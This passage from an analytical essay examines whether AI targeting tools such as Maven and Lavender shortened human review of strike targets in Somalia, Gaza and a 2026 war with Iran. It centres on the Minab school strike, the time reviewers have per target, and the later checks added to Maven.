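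Somalia provides some field evidence from that period. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that introducing Maven there reduced harm to civilians. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which covers the two years before and after Maven arrived in December 2017, alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths came from more strikes and one-third from more deaths per strike.

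Maven did not necessarily cause either part. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the "near certainty" standard that had been associated with fewer civilian casualties in Pakistan. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures are a reason to doubt that Maven made strikes safer, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous.

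### How much review time a target gets

Extra targets can quickly use up the time that software saves. Suppose a headquarters strikes 1,000 targets a day and keeps 20 reviewers on duty around the clock. Staffing those posts would take at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The 20 reviewers on duty provide 28,800 minutes of work a day, or 28.8 minutes per target. If three people must review every target, each can spend 9.6 minutes on it. Doubling the number of targets with the same staff would halve both times.

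Suppose one person has 28.8 minutes to review each target. Without AI, gathering information takes 20 of those minutes, which leaves 8.8 for judgment. If AI cuts the gathering to 2 minutes, the reviewer has 26.8 minutes for judgment, about three times as many.

| Targets a day | One person's time per target | Each person's time if three review it | Left for one person to judge, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
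| 1,000 | 28.8 min | 9.6 min | 26.8 min |
| 2,000 | 14.4 min | 4.8 min | 12.4 min |
| 5,000 | 5.8 min | 1.9 min | 3.8 min |
| 10,000 | 2.9 min | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |

The headquarters could double its targets and still give reviewers more time to judge each one than they had before AI. At about 2,700 targets a day, reviewers would again have 8.8 minutes per target, and any further increase would leave them with less time than before AI.

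The average review time per target can mislead, because reviewers needn't spend the same time on each one. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are simple and take 10 minutes each, more than three hours remain for each of the other 100. Dividing the time this way is the most practical way to combine speed with care, but it depends on knowing which targets are simple. Reviewers would probably class a building as simple if an old record labelled it a naval base, even if its use had since changed.

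### Lavender and the dispute over 20 seconds

The most specific public claim about review time concerns the war in Gaza, and Israel disputes it. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army let staff act on its output with little checking. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

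The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

This dispute may be partly about words, since software that cross-references intelligence can also rank people. The denial is also mainly about procedures, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously because they come from six insiders and include details that would embarrass the speakers. But without the system's logs, nobody outside the military can establish how common 20-second reviews were.

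If the officers are right, a shortage of time is a poor explanation for the 20-second reviews. Reviewing 37,000 people at that speed takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 12,300 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in roughly three weeks. At a 10 percent error rate, up to 3,700 of the labels would have been wrong. The analysts were also in no immediate danger from the people they were reviewing, so neither a short deadline nor the claim about human risk explains why the reviews were so brief.

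The demand for targets may explain them better. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its targeting unit used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza but produced 100 a day with a new AI system during the fighting of 2021. His comparison exaggerates the software's effect because it compares peacetime with war, but he evidently regarded the number of targets as the achievement.

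### The war with Iran

Officials gave the figures for the 2026 war with Iran on the record. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by March 5. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. That averages 342 a day, about a third of the first day's rate.

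Stanley said that Maven "helped" strike those targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. "Helped" and "supported" could each mean anything from finding a target to storing its coordinates. According to DefenseScoop, the military reportedly also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

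The size of AI's contribution is also uncertain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Both comparisons describe an increase in output, but they must be measuring different things. The number of aircraft and missiles available also limits how many targets a force can hit.

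Cooper said in March that people would always make the final decision to shoot, while AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". He said the purpose was to make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is almost exactly Boyd's argument for completing the decision cycle before an opponent does. Cooper's remarks don't show how long a person spends on the final decision.

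Nobody appears to have published that figure. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Witnesses at a Washington hearing in September gave a similar warning (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They may be right, but the number of strikes alone doesn't prove it. At 342 targets a day, the 20 imaginary reviewers would have 84 minutes for each target. How rushed the real reviewers were depends on how many there were and how many proposed targets they rejected, and neither number is public.

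By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Except for urgent targets, such as a mobile missile launcher about to fire, some targets, including most buildings, could presumably have waited for another check without changing the course of the war.

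### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives both counts and identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was using in that war.

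The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so what is known of them comes from testimony and officials who spoke to reporters. The military preliminarily found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data, according to a New York Times report cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). In May, Cooper told Congress that the strike "correlated" with an American attack. A further inquiry went to Central Command in April. An official told reporters that the failures behind the strike "went back years" and involved several layers of possible mistakes, KEYT reports.

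American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval base, though this had been wrong for about ten years. Satellite images show that the school gained its own entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and had a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The UN's fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighboring base hit the school by accident. This is compatible with the explanation about old data, because whoever chose the target could have aimed at that exact building while believing it was part of the base. An indiscriminate attack is also a different crime from deliberately attacking a building known to be a school.

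It is much less clear whether AI contributed. O'Connor summarizes reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Semafor's sources blame people instead. They say that analysts with outdated information had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, and that nobody knows whether anyone requested that comparison. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with other American mistakes, including the 2021 strike in Kabul and the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan.

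On the public evidence, Semafor's sources and Crootof have the stronger case. The false label was older than Maven, and staff working by hand from the same database would have seen it too. AI could still have made the strike more likely indirectly. If slower methods had produced only 100 targets for the first day, this building might not have been among them, or someone might have looked at it more carefully. Both are plausible, but nobody has published evidence for either.

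A shortage of time before firing is also an unconvincing explanation. The building could not move, and the missile hit it in the first hour of a war whose start date the United States had chosen, so planners could have checked the site weeks earlier. Waiting would not have endangered a pilot, because a Tomahawk carries no crew. Conditions for taking more time were about as good as they ever are, but the checks still failed. Public information and recent images showed a school, so another look would probably have exposed the mistake.

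### Evidence that saved time went into checks

The same software can also support tactical patience, which means taking more time to verify a target before striking. A computer can compare thousands of targets with recent satellite images, maps and school listings overnight, a job that would take people weeks, and then pass the doubtful ones to analysts. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes a proposal for automated checks against services such as Google Maps.

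Suppose 130 of the 13,000 targets in Iran had outdated labels. A program that caught 80 percent of these and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would miss 26 mistakes and send about 750 targets to people, of which about one in seven would be a real mistake. The flagged targets would average about 20 a day over 38 days, so each of the 20 reviewers would have a whole day to investigate one.

Central Command has since adopted something like this. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarizes a September Bloomberg report on dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information, and the command has strengthened its rules for updating a planned target before anyone approves the strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases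 itself, so a person has to fix any errors in them.

These changes are the strongest evidence that time saved by AI is going back into checks, and they directly address the failure at Minab. But they came after the strike, and there are no public figures for how many targets the new checks have ruled out. By September the command was also short of targets, which makes it easier to spend time on checks. Keeping the same rules on the first day of another war would be a harder test.

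The Pentagon's staff cuts suggest different priorities. In 2022 it began a program to reduce civilian harm that included mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one. Software that flags 20 doubtful targets a day is of limited use if one person has to investigate them all.

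Larry Lewis's studies of drone strikes found similar failures to question a mistaken belief. He told O'Connor that AI can speed up the errors militaries already make. Lewis thinks checking the results afterward matters more than settling whether a person or a machine should decide. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Hudson proposes a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The Minab inquiry shows how far current practice is from that. The military hit its 13,000 targets within 38 days, but nine months after the Minab strike it had not published an explanation of it.
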